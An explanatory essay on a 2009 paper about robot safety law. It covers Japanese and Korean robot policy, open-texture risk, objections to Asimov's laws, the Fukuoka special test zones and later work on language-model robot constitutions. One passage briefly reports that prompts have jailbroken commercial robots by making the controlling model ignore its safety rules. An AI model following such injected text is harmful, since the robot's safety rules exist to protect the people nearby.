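# Weng, Chen and Sun on robot safety law in Japan and South Korea and the Tokku special zones

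## The 2009 paper and the robot policies it surveyed

Robot safety law covers how to keep machines from injuring people and who pays when they do. For decades it dealt almost entirely with factory arms. In April 2009 three researchers from Taiwan, Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun, published an article about what should follow once robots left the factory. "Toward the Human–Robot Co-Existence Society: On Safety Intelligence for Next Generation Robots" fills sixteen pages of the first volume of the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. It surveys the plans of Japan and South Korea, whose officials expected robots to live among their citizens by about 2030. It then proposes basing robot law on "safety intelligence", a set of restrictions that designers build into a robot's AI solely to keep its behaviour within safe limits. It also briefly describes Japanese special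 zones where developers could test robots on public streets. The zones resemble what regulators now call a sandbox, a supervised and limited trial of a new product from which the regulator also learns.

The article was the third version of the argument. In *The Legal Crisis of Next Generation Robots*, a paper for a conference on AI and law at Stanford Law School in June 2007, Weng, Chen and Sun (2007) argued that rules for industrial robots would stop working as robots became more autonomous. *Safety Intelligence and Legal Machine Language* (2008), their chapter in a book on service robots, added doubts about Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and a proposal to write safety rules directly into a robot's code. At that time Weng worked at an agency of Taiwan's interior ministry, Chen at the National Nano Device Laboratories and Sun at National Chiao Tung University. Weng continued to work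 on robot law. Tohoku University's *Are we ready for the ethical challenges of AI and robots?* (2025) introduces him as an associate professor at Kyushu University with a second post at Tohoku, the chair of a working group at the engineering body IEEE, and a co-editor of a 46-chapter Cambridge handbook on the law of human–robot interaction.

### Why fences were no longer enough

Older industrial robots are strong and fast, and they cannot tell people from objects, so engineers made them safe by keeping people away. Kabe's *Conditions for Safe Human-Robot-Interaction (HRI)* describes putting guards around the machine and stopping its dangerous movements when somebody approaches. International standards such as ISO 10218-1:2006, which covers the design of industrial robots, take the same approach. The designer identifies the hazards in advance and reduces them one by one, with emergency stops,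 protective stops and speed limits. The 2006 edition allowed people and robots to share a workspace, but only in industry and only with the robot's speed, force or power limited.

Fences and automatic stops don't suit a nursing robot, which has to be close to a patient to lift them. Kabe also points to a change in who buys robots, since industrial robots are sold between businesses while service robots are sold to consumers. An employer can train the people who work beside a robot and keep everyone else out, which is hard to do in a home with toddlers and visitors.

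Weng and colleagues use the term "next-generation robots" for robots that work with some autonomy near people, in homes, streets or shared workplaces. They divide the law that these robots need into two parts. Pre-safety regulation reduces risk before anyone uses the robot, through design standards, risk assessment and testing. Post-safety regulation covers liability and compensation after harm has occurred. Most of the paper concerns pre-safety regulation, because the authors doubted that a designer could list in advance everything that might go wrong in a home.

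Weng, Chen and Sun give the death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, as their example of what goes wrong. In 1981 he entered the restricted area around a robot without switching it off completely, and its arm pushed him into neighbouring machinery. The paper mistakenly presents Urada as the first person on record killed by a robot. Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot* names Robert Williams, who died on 25 January 1979 at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. Williams climbed into the storage racks to get parts by hand because the one-ton machine that fetched them was running slowly, and its arm struck him in the head. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023), in *Robots Are Already Killing People*, also put Williams's death first and Urada's two years later.

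The slip does little damage to the argument, and Williams would have been the better example because his case involves both pre-safety and post-safety. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, his family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, which is a complaint about pre-safety. The jury took two and a half hours to order the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay the family 10 million dollars, which is post-safety. The order of the two deaths matters less than the fact that each man entered the machine's space because the machine was not running properly. Separation protects people only until someone has a reason to enter the robot's space, and people who have a robot in their kitchen always have a reason.

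### What Japan had planned by 2009

The Japanese part of the survey covers the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and its Robot Policy Committee. The committee divided the new robots into next-generation industrial robots, which would work beside employees and switch between tasks, and service robots, which would clean, guard, nurse and entertain. It also graded the danger to people on three levels. Its three policy tasks were to build a market, ensure safety and develop the key technologies. The committee found that there was no method for evaluating the safety of these robots, and without one, nobody could assign a given robot to a danger level.

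The ministry had begun work on rules earlier, and its officials described the plan to reporters in May 2006. The Japan Times' *Robots will have to comply with safety guidelines* (2006) lists the main requirements: enough sensors to keep a robot from running into people, soft and light materials in case it did, and an emergency shut-off button. Japan already had safety guidelines for industrial robots under its occupational health and safety law. The officials expected to need new ones because a shrinking population would cause a labour shortage, which large numbers of robots might fill.

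A draft followed in the spring of 2007, titled "Draft Guidelines to Secure the Safe Performance of Next Generation Robots". *Japan drafts rules for advanced robots* (2007), a news report on the site Phys.org, quotes its definition of risk as a combination of how often a danger occurs and how serious it is, which is the usual formula in machine safety. Engineers need figures for both, but no family had yet lived with these robots, so there were no figures for how often dangers would occur. Another proposal in the draft would have helped fill that gap. Conscious Robots' *The Safe Performance of Robots*, a blog account from the same year, describes a 60-page document with a plan for a central database of injuries caused by robots, open to manufacturers. The robots themselves would have to log and report the injuries. The drafters left stricter measures to a later panel of industrialists, academics,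 officials and lawyers. The ministry issued its final guidelines in July 2007, without the force of law.

Safety rules were still unsettled in September 2008, when a new study group on robot industry policy began to meet. A Cabinet Office paper lists what each kind of member wanted to discuss. Academics, service providers, manufacturers, research institutes and users all named safety standards and rules, but their lists otherwise differed, with some including business models and others foreign competition. *Consideration on safety for emerging technology*, which a safety journal accepted in November 2009, presents case studies of seven service robots by Kabe, Tanaka and colleagues. They found that manufacturers were already selling such machines while worldwide guidelines lagged behind.

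Weng and colleagues were therefore right to report in 2009 that a safety evaluation method was missing, and Japan spent the next years trying to develop one. The state technology agency NEDO ran a project to bring robots for daily-life support into use. NEDO's interim evaluation of the *Life-Support Robot Practical Application Project* (2011) lists research on ways to verify safety first among the project's five themes. The other four cover mobile robots under human control, mobile robots that mostly steer themselves, robots that people wear, and robots that people ride. In 2014 an international standard, ISO 13482, set requirements specifically for personal care robots. The question of how to evaluate safety has since come up again for robots that run on modern AI, and in July 2026 a robotics group at Japan's AI Safety Institute published the *Guide to Safety Evaluation Perspectives for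 AI Robotics* (2026).

### South Korea's charter and the Act behind it

South Korea's government started with ethics when its commerce ministry announced a Robot Ethics Charter in March 2007 and promised to finish it within the year. According to TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter*, robotics was one of the country's ten official "growth engines", and a taskforce would review thinking abroad before drafting the charter. At a robotics conference in Rome that April, an official gave three reasons for the project, including Korea's ageing population. Weng and colleagues took their account of the charter's purpose from his talk.

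Reporters described the contents of South Korea's ethical code differently. Kim Dae-won of Myongji University led a drafting team of twelve scientists, doctors, psychologists and robot developers. In Dawn's *S Korea on way to becoming full-fledged robot producer*, he speaks of rules on "how far robotic technology can go". Conscious Robots mentions marks to identify individual robots, measures against illegal use, and data privacy. The headline in Reuters' archive, *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007), suggests that the code would protect robots as well as the people around them.

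The government never adopted the charter, which *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024) describes as forgotten. Hardly anyone discussed the draft seriously for ten years. A group of scholars published a revised version in 2018, hoping to use the public excitement about a "fourth industrial revolution", but in 2024 the text was still a draft with no formal plan for adoption. Park and colleagues offer two explanations. Most Korean robots were in factories, so the public seldom encountered one. And after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016, questions that might have been treated as robot governance became part of the larger debate about AI.

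A third explanation lies in the statute behind the charter. The Korean parliament passed the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* in March 2008, thirteen months before the paper appeared, yet Weng and colleagues do not discuss it. Under Article 18 the government "may" enact a charter, but it has no duty to do so and no deadline. The Act also defines the charter more narrowly than the newspapers had suggested, as a code of conduct for the people who develop, make and use intelligent robots, not the robots themselves. It defines an intelligent robot as a mechanical device that perceives its surroundings, discerns circumstances and moves of its own accord.

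As its title indicates, the Act was a law for promoting an industry. It provided for a basic plan every five years, public money, special investment companies, a state institute for the robot industry, and "robotlands", which are designated areas with exhibition halls and other facilities for robots. In the text as it stood in January 2016, a fund manager who misplaced an investment company's assets could be imprisoned for up to five years, and the operator of an unapproved robotland for up to one, but no penalty covered the sale of a dangerous robot. That month, parliament removed the Act's quality certification scheme and moved existing certificates to the general law on industrial standards.

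This omission is the clearest sign that Weng and colleagues worked largely from ministry policy papers, conference talks and press reports, which record what officials intended. These sources are good evidence of the mood in Tokyo and Seoul around 2007 but weak evidence of what manufacturers had to do, and the paper contains little about those requirements in either country. A reader could conclude that Korea was about to regulate robots through ethics, when the binding text at the time mostly concerned investment and building permits.

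Parliament has since extended the Act, which was due to expire on 30 June 2018, to 30 June 2028. An amendment on outdoor mobile robots, the kind that deliver parcels or patrol, came into force on 17 November 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Intelligent Robot Development and Promotion Act*. The official list of articles from the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025) no longer includes the chapter on investment companies. It has a new chapter on the safety certification of outdoor mobile robots, the withdrawal of certificates and compulsory insurance, and a new article on liability for damage. In the paper's terms, Korea now has pre-safety regulation (the certificate) and post-safety regulation (the insurance), but only for outdoor mobile robots. Article 18 also remains. The decree that implements the Act, in the version of the Ministry of Trade, Industry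 and Resources (2024), has articles on a robot ethics advisory committee and on the content of the charter, although nobody has enacted the charter.

In September 2026 Han Byung-do, floor leader of the Democratic Party, submitted a separate bill that would cover trials, commercial use and safety management of mobile robots in one law, according to Edaily's *Han Byung-do Proposes "Special Robot Act"* (2026). Lee Seok-hoon's *Lower Regulatory Hurdles, Bigger Budgets* (2026) reports that by mid-October the trade ministry had eased rules that kept four-legged robots and mobile humanoids out of workplaces. The order of priorities is similar to that of the 2008 Act.

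### The forecasts and what happened

Much of the paper's urgency comes from figures that the two governments and their industries supplied. According to a Japanese forecast, next-generation robots would generate up to 7.2 trillion yen of economic activity by 2025. In 2007, Conscious Robots had reported that Japan's market for domestic robots would be worth more than 3.3 trillion yen within fifteen years. Neither forecast came close to being met. The Japan Robot Association put the country's total output of industrial robots at about one trillion yen in 2022, a record year, and those were mainly factory machines rather than the next-generation robots in the forecast. The comparison is rough because the 7.2 trillion yen also included services and applications, but no definition would close a gap that large.

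The pattern was similar in South Korea that year. Park and colleagues report from official statistics that sales were 2,974.7 billion won for industrial robots and 982.3 billion for service robots. Service robots made up about a quarter of the total, thirteen years after the transformation of daily life by such robots was predicted in the 2009 paper. They had become a real business, but a much smaller one than planners in either country had in mind.

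The forecast for household robots was also wrong. Weng and colleagues give 2020 as the Korean target for a robot in every home, while Dawn reported in 2007 that the target was 2013. A generous count might include robot vacuum cleaners, but the planners had companions and helpers in mind, and Park and colleagues still describe a public with few chances to meet a robot in daily life.

These failures affect the paper's timing more than its reasoning. A safety fence is no use in a living room, whether the robot arrives in 2013 or 2033. But Weng, Chen and Sun were asking legislators to prepare for a society they dated to 2030, and the slow market removed the pressure to prepare. Korea's charter fell into obscurity while the market was slow.

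The 2030 date is still open, and the pressure has returned. Lee Na-yeon's *Robot and Physical AI Legislation Speeds Up, but Safety and Liability Standards Diverge* (2026), published by ZDNet Korea in late November, reported that the Korean parliament was hurrying robot bills through while each ministry regulated in its own way. The article reports criticisms about the burden of safety certification on companies, who is liable after an accident, and the lack of social norms for people and robots living together.

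## Safety intelligence and the case against Asimov's laws

Weng and colleagues called the dangers that no designer can list in advance "open-texture risk". The name comes from legal philosophy, where H. L. A. Hart used "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961) for a feature of general rules. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The word "vehicle" clearly covers a car, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Better drafting can change which cases are doubtful but cannot eliminate them, because the drafter does not know what people will one day bring to the park, so judges decide those cases as they come up.

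A household robot has no judge to consult when a rule is unclear. Suppose its designers give it the rule "do not hand a sharp object to a child". Handing a carving knife to a four-year-old falls within the rule's core, so the robot should refuse. Harder cases include blunt-tipped scissors for a seven-year-old's homework, a paring knife for a fourteen-year-old who is making dinner, and a drinking glass, which is sharp only if it breaks. The rule also has a gap, since a robot that puts the carving knife on a low table within the four-year-old's reach has not handed it to anyone. The designers could add a rule about low tables, but "low" and "within reach" would also be unclear in some cases.

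Lawyers met this difficulty long before engineers did. Foresight Institute's *Robo-ethics paper and Open-Texture Risk*, an early blog response to the 2009 article, illustrates it with two men at a lunch counter. One leaves a dime as a tip and goes. The other slides the dime to his own place, so that it looks like his tip, and leaves. The waitress still gets the dime, and the second man never picked it up and owed no tip, yet everyone feels that he stole something. The blogger concludes that any formal system needs some common-sense way to fill the gaps between its rules, and that this is the hard problem of AI. This is a difficulty for Weng and colleagues, who wanted robots to be safe in uncertain situations without giving them human-like understanding. Weng kept working on the problem, and the publication list at CNR, Italy's national research council, includes his 2014 doctoral dissertation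 on open-texture risk at Peking University.

### What safety intelligence adds

Weng, Chen and Sun propose to address open-texture risk with safety intelligence, the built-in restrictions on a robot's behaviour. In their 2007 conference paper, Weng and colleagues classed it as one of several "robot sociability problems" and called it crucial to any future robot law.

The robot with the knife shows how safety intelligence differs from machine standards and product liability. A machine standard would cap the gripper's force and the arm's speed, whatever the robot was holding and whoever stood in front of it. Product liability would compensate the child for a cut afterwards. Safety intelligence would stop the arm from moving the knife towards the child, so it has to work while the robot is acting and take account of the situation. It is much narrower than moral judgement. A robot with moral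 judgement might consider whether a fourteen-year-old's wish to learn to cook is worth the risk of a cut, whereas safety intelligence only restricts what the robot does in pursuit of its other tasks. In the paper's terms, it belongs to pre-safety regulation, because someone has to design it before the robot goes into use.

The reasoning has held up well. Alexander Robey, who studied attacks on AI-controlled robots at the University of Pennsylvania, makes much the same case in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*. He explains that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough for older robots because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. Robots running modern AI take in many more kinds of input and respond to the world in real time, so they need several layers of protection.

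### Asimov's laws and the robot as servant

Most people who have heard of rules inside a robot have heard of Isaac Asimov's. His Three Laws of Robotics first appeared in the story "Runaround" in 1942:

1. A robot must not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

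Weng and colleagues rejected Asimov's laws as a basis for robot safety and gave three reasons, under the headings machine meta-ethics, formality and regulation.

The meta-ethical objection goes back to the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, who drew it from Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man". It starts from the premise that nobody may force a being with moral standing to live as a servant. The Second Law makes the robot a servant, and the Third ranks its survival below any order it receives. Another premise is that a robot clever enough to understand and apply such laws might well have moral standing, in which case it would be wrong to impose them on it.

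The argument is valid, but it applies mainly to robots with human-like intelligence, which Weng and colleagues also proposed banning. For simpler machines, the objection needs a different basis, which Kant provides. He held that people have no direct duties to animals but should still not be cruel to them, because a man who mistreats his dog becomes hard in his dealings with other people. By the same reasoning, people should not abuse a robot that looks and behaves somewhat like a person, even if it feels nothing.

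Kant's argument may well justify a rule against tormenting robots, but that rule would restrict people and would give designers no reason to make robots less obedient. A farmer can expect obedience from a sheepdog without becoming cruel, and a legislature could forbid owners to order a robot to wreck itself for fun while keeping nearly all of the Three Laws. The meta-ethical objection to the laws is therefore weak for robots without moral standing.

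### Can a robot follow a rule in plain English?

The formality objection is that the Three Laws are written in ordinary words such as "harm", whose meaning depends on context. Computers in 2009 executed formal instructions, and no programmer knew how to turn those words into instructions without losing most of their meaning. A robot therefore could not apply the laws, however good they were. When asked about Asimov's laws that year, other roboticists gave the same answer: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?"

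Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) quote that remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* to show how much had changed. Their team at Google DeepMind worked with robot constitutions, which are plain-language rules for safe behaviour that a developer puts at the start of an AI model's prompt. They also built the ASIMOV Benchmark to test what they call semantic safety, which means respecting common-sense constraints too numerous to list, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. Semantic safety addresses the same problem as open-texture risk.

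Staging thousands of household accidents would be unsafe, so the team generated images of dangerous scenes. They started with harmless pictures of homes and offices taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. One model proposed a dangerous change to each scene, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator edited the picture to match. The first model then wrote contexts and instructions for the new picture, along with rules to prevent the bad outcomes, and the team assembled its constitutions from those rules. Another part of the benchmark starts from hospital injury reports. The full collection has about 2.9 million instructions, nearly all for training. The test set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 labels from human voters.

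Context can determine whether an instruction is safe. An instruction to pick up the chainsaw and cut off a table leg is fine for a robot demolishing a wooden structure but alarming for a robot butler clearing the table after dinner. In another example, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model classified this instruction as breaking a general rule about fire or electrical hazards, which did not need to mention stoves, and generated an alternative in which the robot turned the stove off first.

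The models' judgements matched the human ones in 84.3% of cases with the best generated constitution, which was better than with no constitution or with rules written by people. The team also had a model amend the rules to make them more nuanced, which raised agreement for one constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%. The work dates from March 2025, and current models would probably score higher. But even a model that disagrees with people in about one case in six can clearly interpret ordinary language, so the formality objection is out of date as a claim about what machines can do.

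Such models can now also move a robot's body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only its own notes and code, and then faced ten new scenes per task with different rooms and lighting. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Performance depends heavily on how the model is connected to the robot. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller.

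None of this shows that a robot that understands a rule will follow it. The DeepMind questions mostly test whether a model can judge that an instruction is undesirable or breaks a rule. Artificial Analysis measured whether the robot finished its task, and a robot that fails in 39 episodes out of 100 may break a rule it understands, for example by dropping a pan. Robots can also be attacked. Sermanet and colleagues report that other researchers had already jailbroken commercial robots, using prompts that made the controlling language model ignore its safety rules. A constitution in a prompt is vulnerable to this because an attacker can add text that counters it.

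The DeepMind team found that very short and general constitutions depend more on the underlying model being well-intended, while long and detailed ones held up better when the model was hostile or compromised. This counts against three short laws, though Weng and colleagues gave a different reason for rejecting them. Asimov himself described another way the laws could fail in "Runaround", where a robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous place. Speedy understands the Second and Third Laws and obeys both, so it runs in circles around the fuel until a human walks into danger and the First Law overrides the rest.

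### Who decides what the rules mean

The regulation objection would stand even if robots understood English perfectly, because someone would still have to decide what "harm" covers. In a legal system, parliament writes the rule, courts interpret it, and a person who disagrees can appeal. Nobody has that job in Asimov's scheme, so either the robot decides on the spot or its manufacturer has decided beforehand, and neither has any public authority to do so.

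This is the strongest of the three objections, and it applies to far more than Asimov's laws, including the alternative that Weng, Chen and Sun propose. Sermanet and colleagues declined to recommend one constitution for all robots because rules have to suit different legal, cultural and administrative settings. In their benchmark, human raters decided by vote what counted as undesirable. That is a reasonable way to find out what most people would accept, but nobody can appeal against the result.

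### Legal Machine Language

The alternative is Legal Machine Language, which puts rules in the robot's code instead of using laws written in ordinary language. Weng and colleagues explain in their 2008 chapter that it would use non-verbal information from the robot's sensors and actuators, and would protect robots as well as people. Engineers would have to build a "biomorphic nerve reflex system", similar to the reflex that makes a person pull their hand off a hot stove before thinking.

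The idea draws on three older ones. Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, argued in 1999 that "code is law", because the design of software controls what people can do online as effectively as a statute. The control works differently, though, since a driver can break a speed limit and pay the fine, while a user without the password cannot open the file. Lessig was writing about constraints on people, whereas Weng and colleagues wanted to put the constraint inside the robot.

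The second idea comes from computer animation. In 1987 Craig Reynolds simulated realistic flocks of birds using a few local rules. Each bird kept its distance from its neighbours, matched their speed and direction, and stayed near the middle of the group. The birds rarely collided, though none had any concept of a flock or a collision. Weng and colleagues took this as a sign that orderly and safe behaviour does not require understanding.

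Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology supplied the most developed model, a software architecture meant to keep armed military robots within the laws of war. One component, ethical behavioural control, limits what each of the robot's behaviours can produce. An ethical governor then checks the resulting action just before the robot carries it out, and blocks or changes it if it breaks a rule. The architecture also includes an interface with the human operator, who has to accept responsibility for the mission and for any decision to override the governor.

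Weng and colleagues did not take their proposal nearly as far. They give no syntax for the language, no worked rule and no test. A simple rule is easy to write, such as one that opens the gripper within a certain number of milliseconds if its sensors measure more than a certain force. But this is close to what machine standards already require, and it deals with a danger that engineers had foreseen. The rule about sharp objects and children is harder to write, because to apply it without words, the robot needs software that sorts what its cameras detect into "child" and "not child", and somebody has to choose the examples and set the threshold. The line between the two categories is still uncertain, but the uncertainty is now in the training data, where a court would have trouble finding it.

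A fixed rule in code has one advantage over a constitution, because it works regardless of what the language model has concluded or an attacker has persuaded it to do. It makes sense as one of the layers that Robey recommends, underneath a model that can interpret the situation. Weng and colleagues presented it as a replacement for rules in ordinary language, but it is too weak for that. They republished the chapter in 2019 in a volume in honour of Hajime Yoshino, and in its abstract they still propose safety intelligence as the way to deal with open-texture risk.

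Weng returned to the question of authority in a 2015 paper with Yusuke Sugahara, Kenji Hashimoto and Atsuo Takanishi. He argued that rules in a robot's code need a basis in law and that governments should not leave them to manufacturers. This partly answers the regulation objection. If a statute sets the threshold for "child", citizens can at least read it and complain to their representatives, which they cannot do with a company's source code.

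### The guide dog and the proposed ban

Weng and colleagues also distinguished two types of artificial ethics. In Type 1, people decide what safe behaviour is and build it into the robot. In Type 2, the robot would reason about right and wrong for itself, as a person does. The authors wanted Type 1 for next-generation robots, and compared it to the behaviour of a guide dog. The dog gets a blind person safely across a street without knowing any traffic law or having a theory of right and wrong. Its trainers have shaped its behaviour, and within that training it copes with streets it has never seen.

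The comparison is good within limits, but it takes as given something engineers did not have. A dog already has perception and caution, which evolved over millions of years, and a trainer only has to direct them.

Type 2 would require what Weng, Chen and Sun call human-based intelligence, meaning human-like abstract thought with some self-awareness. They proposed banning it in robots, partly on the basis of a category from Shuji Hashimoto, a roboticist at Waseda University in Tokyo. Hashimoto described robots as a "Third Existence", machines that resemble living things but are not self-aware, and so are neither living beings nor ordinary objects. A robot with human-based intelligence would no longer fit the category, and might have interests of its own for the law to weigh against those of people. The 2008 chapter is less strict. It leaves legal scholars to define safety content for robots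 with "a certain degree of 'self-awareness'". The inner quotation marks may indicate something less than human self-awareness, but Weng, Chen and Sun needed to say how much they would allow.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) discuss the proposal in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of ways to deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. They put Weng and colleagues under the heading "Outlaw AGI". In their summary, AGI would force society to move from human-centred values to dual values, those of robots and those of humans, and Weng and colleagues consider a ban to avoid this, either permanently or until someone finds a way to resolve conflicts between the two. The survey also cites the same work among early attempts to fit AGI into existing law.

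Sotala and Yampolskiy did not think that a ban would work. They found no case of people giving up a general technology with so many good uses, and no theoretical reason to expect one. Supporters of bans had cited Japan's turn away from firearms in the 1600s and the chemicals DDT and CFCs. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that Japan later fought in the Second World War, and that DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably does not. They also reported James Hughes's argument that a ban would only move the research to other countries.

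"Outlaw AGI" is a slightly unfair label, because Weng and colleagues wanted to keep human-based intelligence out of robots, which would not restrict research on other computers. Their proposal is closer to what Ray Kurzweil calls fine-grained relinquishment in the same survey, in which a government forbids some dangerous uses of a technology but permits general work on it. A narrow ban avoids some of the objections to a total one, but it depends on a clear boundary between robots and the rest of computing, and that boundary has become hard to find. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected the company's GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and a set of brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The result was very good after five attempts. OpenAI had advertised the same model for jobs such as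 formatting legal documents, so enforcing the ban today would require regulating what people may connect the model to.

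## How Japan's special zones let robots onto public streets

Weng, Chen and Sun covered Japan's test zones in about two paragraphs of their 2009 paper. They described a "Robot Development Empiricism Area" in Fukuoka and Kitakyushu, two cities on the southern island of Kyushu. ("Empiricism" is an awkward translation of a Japanese term for practical trials.) They said the zone offered tax relief and an exemption from certification for radio experiments in the 5 GHz band.

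Neither benefit appears in the official plan for the zone, which Fukuoka Prefecture and the two cities drew up in 2003. The plan contains only one special measure, number 103 on a national list, which concerns road tests. According to *Issues and Prospects for Regulatory Reform in the Special Zone System*, a Japanese study, the law behind the zones covered only regulations. Any tax relief for robot companies in Fukuoka must therefore have come from another programme, and the radio exemption may have too.

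Weng's 2015 paper with Sugahara, Hashimoto and Takanishi is a much better guide to the law. It uses "Tokku", the Japanese word for special zone, and calls a Tokku for testing robot technology an "RT special zone".

### How a city obtained an exception

Parliament passed the special zones law in 2002, out of concern that outdated national rules were holding back businesses and local governments. Anyone whose project ran into such a rule, including a town or a company, could propose a change. Officials in the Cabinet Secretariat then negotiated with the responsible ministry on the proposer's behalf. If the ministry agreed, the change went onto a list of special measures. Any local government could then apply to use a measure from the list in its own area, and the prime minister approved the zones.

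Fukuoka had been preparing for some time. In June 2002 the city hosted RoboCup, a football tournament for robots, which drew 188 teams and about 120,000 spectators. A year later Fukuoka Prefecture and the cities of Fukuoka and Kitakyushu founded a robot industry council, which had 124 member organisations by September 2003. Kitakyushu had manufacturers, including one of the world's leading makers of industrial robots, and Fukuoka had software companies.

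The government approved the zone on 28 November 2003. It covered the whole of both cities. The applicants planned to have robots walk along pavements and climb steps in shopping streets, in front of city hall and in hospitals, with a moderate number of people around. They expected the results to help with later rules on safety standards, registration and compensation.

### What the police measure changed

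Before 2003, developers had trouble finding out whether testing a robot on the street was legal. Wakamatsu (2006), in *Fukuoka's robot zone breeding ground for innovation*, reported that the Road Traffic Act did not provide for motor-driven machines other than cars and motorcycles, and that the police might stop an experiment. Article 77 of the Act lets a local police chief permit unusual uses of a road, but it was unclear whether this covered robot tests, according to the annex to an official evaluation.

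The article covers activities that seriously affect ordinary traffic, such as festivals and film shoots, if the prefecture's public safety commission has listed them. To carry out the measure, the National Police Agency planned to have the commissions amend their rules so that their lists clearly included robot walking tests.

Measure 103 therefore suspended no part of traffic law. It even confirmed that a developer had to apply to the police, which some may have hoped to avoid. In return, the developer got a procedure with a predictable result. The police chief has to grant permission in any of three cases:

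- The activity is unlikely to obstruct traffic.
- Conditions attached to the permission would remove the obstruction.
- The activity would obstruct traffic, but the public interest or social custom makes it unavoidable.

In 2003, a police chief knew what could go wrong at a festival but had probably never seen a walking robot. According to the 2015 paper, the police had to weigh the content of the experiment, the robot's capability, size, weight and speed, the nearby traffic, and the injuries the robot might cause.

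Waseda University's WL-16RII, one of the robots in the tests, shows how these criteria work together. It was a pair of mechanical legs with a seat on top, weighed 52 kg and could carry a person up steps. Carrying a 60 kg passenger at a walking speed of 1 km/h, it would have only about 4 joules of kinetic energy, so it would look harmless if judged on speed alone. But if robot and passenger toppled and dropped half a metre, their combined 112 kg would release about 550 joules, more than a hundred times as much. Steps make a fall more likely and put anyone standing below in its path.

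A police chief could still approve the test after considering all this. The obvious conditions would be to close the steps to other people, place helpers on both sides of the passenger and choose a quiet hour. The test would then fit the second of the three cases.

### The Waseda tests and a fall on sloping tiles

Takanishi's laboratory at Waseda tested two-legged robots at several places in the Fukuoka zone between 2004 and 2007. According to the 2015 paper, these were the first tests of two-legged robots on public roads anywhere. Besides WL-16RII, the team tested WABIAN-2R, a humanoid with a trunk and arms. The surfaces included steps and ordinary paving. The best-documented failure happened on the paving, when WABIAN-2R fell over on tiles that sloped by 2 to 5 degrees.

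Most pedestrians would not notice such a slope, but it raises one end of a 25 cm foot by between 0.9 and 2.2 cm. A robot that has planned its step for flat ground lands on the edge of its foot, which reduces its area of support and leaves it a fraction of a second to shift its weight. The varying angle makes this harder, because a correction that suits one tile may be wrong for the next. The fall is a mild case of open-texture risk, because engineers know that pavements slope.

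Suppose a robot of this kind, bought from a manufacturer, fell on a passer-by. Under Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994, the manufacturer has to pay if a defect in the product caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can ordinarily expect, as the robot clearly would if a force sensor in its foot gave false readings. The victim would not need to prove that the manufacturer had been careless.

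Every part may also have worked as designed. The sensors measured the slope correctly, and the control software calculated several foot placements and selected one that failed. The fall then seems to result from the machine's own decision, and the manufacturer can argue that it delivered a sound robot that made a reasonable choice on a bad surface. The robot cannot pay damages, since it has no legal personality and no money. A court would have to ask whether software that can make such a choice is defective, or whether the person who sent the robot down that street was negligent. For the Waseda prototypes, negligence was the more likely basis for a claim, because the Act covers products that a manufacturer has delivered and the university was running its own machines.

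A data recorder like the one in an aircraft would settle part of this. It could store the forces on each foot, the tilt of the body, the commands to the motors and how the motors moved. If the log showed that a foot sensor had reported level ground on a 5-degree tile, the cause would be a faulty part. If the readings were right and the motors had moved as commanded, investigators would examine the software next. The recorder could not determine how much safety the public may expect from a walking robot, which is a legal judgement.

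### Ten-year targets and the record

The zone plan contains unusually precise forecasts: about 10 experiments in the first year and, within roughly ten years, about 250 experiments, 100 companies founded or newly entering the industry, 1,900 jobs and 50 robots in practical use.

The Japanese plan also forecast a 450 *oku* yen increase in manufacturers' shipments. An *oku* is 100 million, so this is 45 billion yen, not the 450 billion yen given in the 2015 paper. The smaller amount also fits the jobs forecast better, since it works out at about 24 million yen of shipments per job instead of 240 million.

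By June 2006, according to Wakamatsu, Fukuoka had hosted 65 street experiments and Kitakyushu 21, with robots that went shopping or patrolled residential areas. Tmsuk, a young Kitakyushu company, ran many of them. After two and a half years, the zone was ahead of schedule, with the 86 experiments making up about a third of its ten-year target.

The 2015 paper, however, reports only 22 road-use permissions. The two figures measure different things, since one permission can cover several runs on different days. If both refer to the same tests, each permission covered about four experiments on average. The newspaper may also have included tests on private land, which need no police permission, although it said all the tests took place on the street. The difference cannot be explained without the police files. The newspaper's figure is better for judging whether the plan met its target, because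 the plan also counted experiments and included private spaces such as hospitals and shops.

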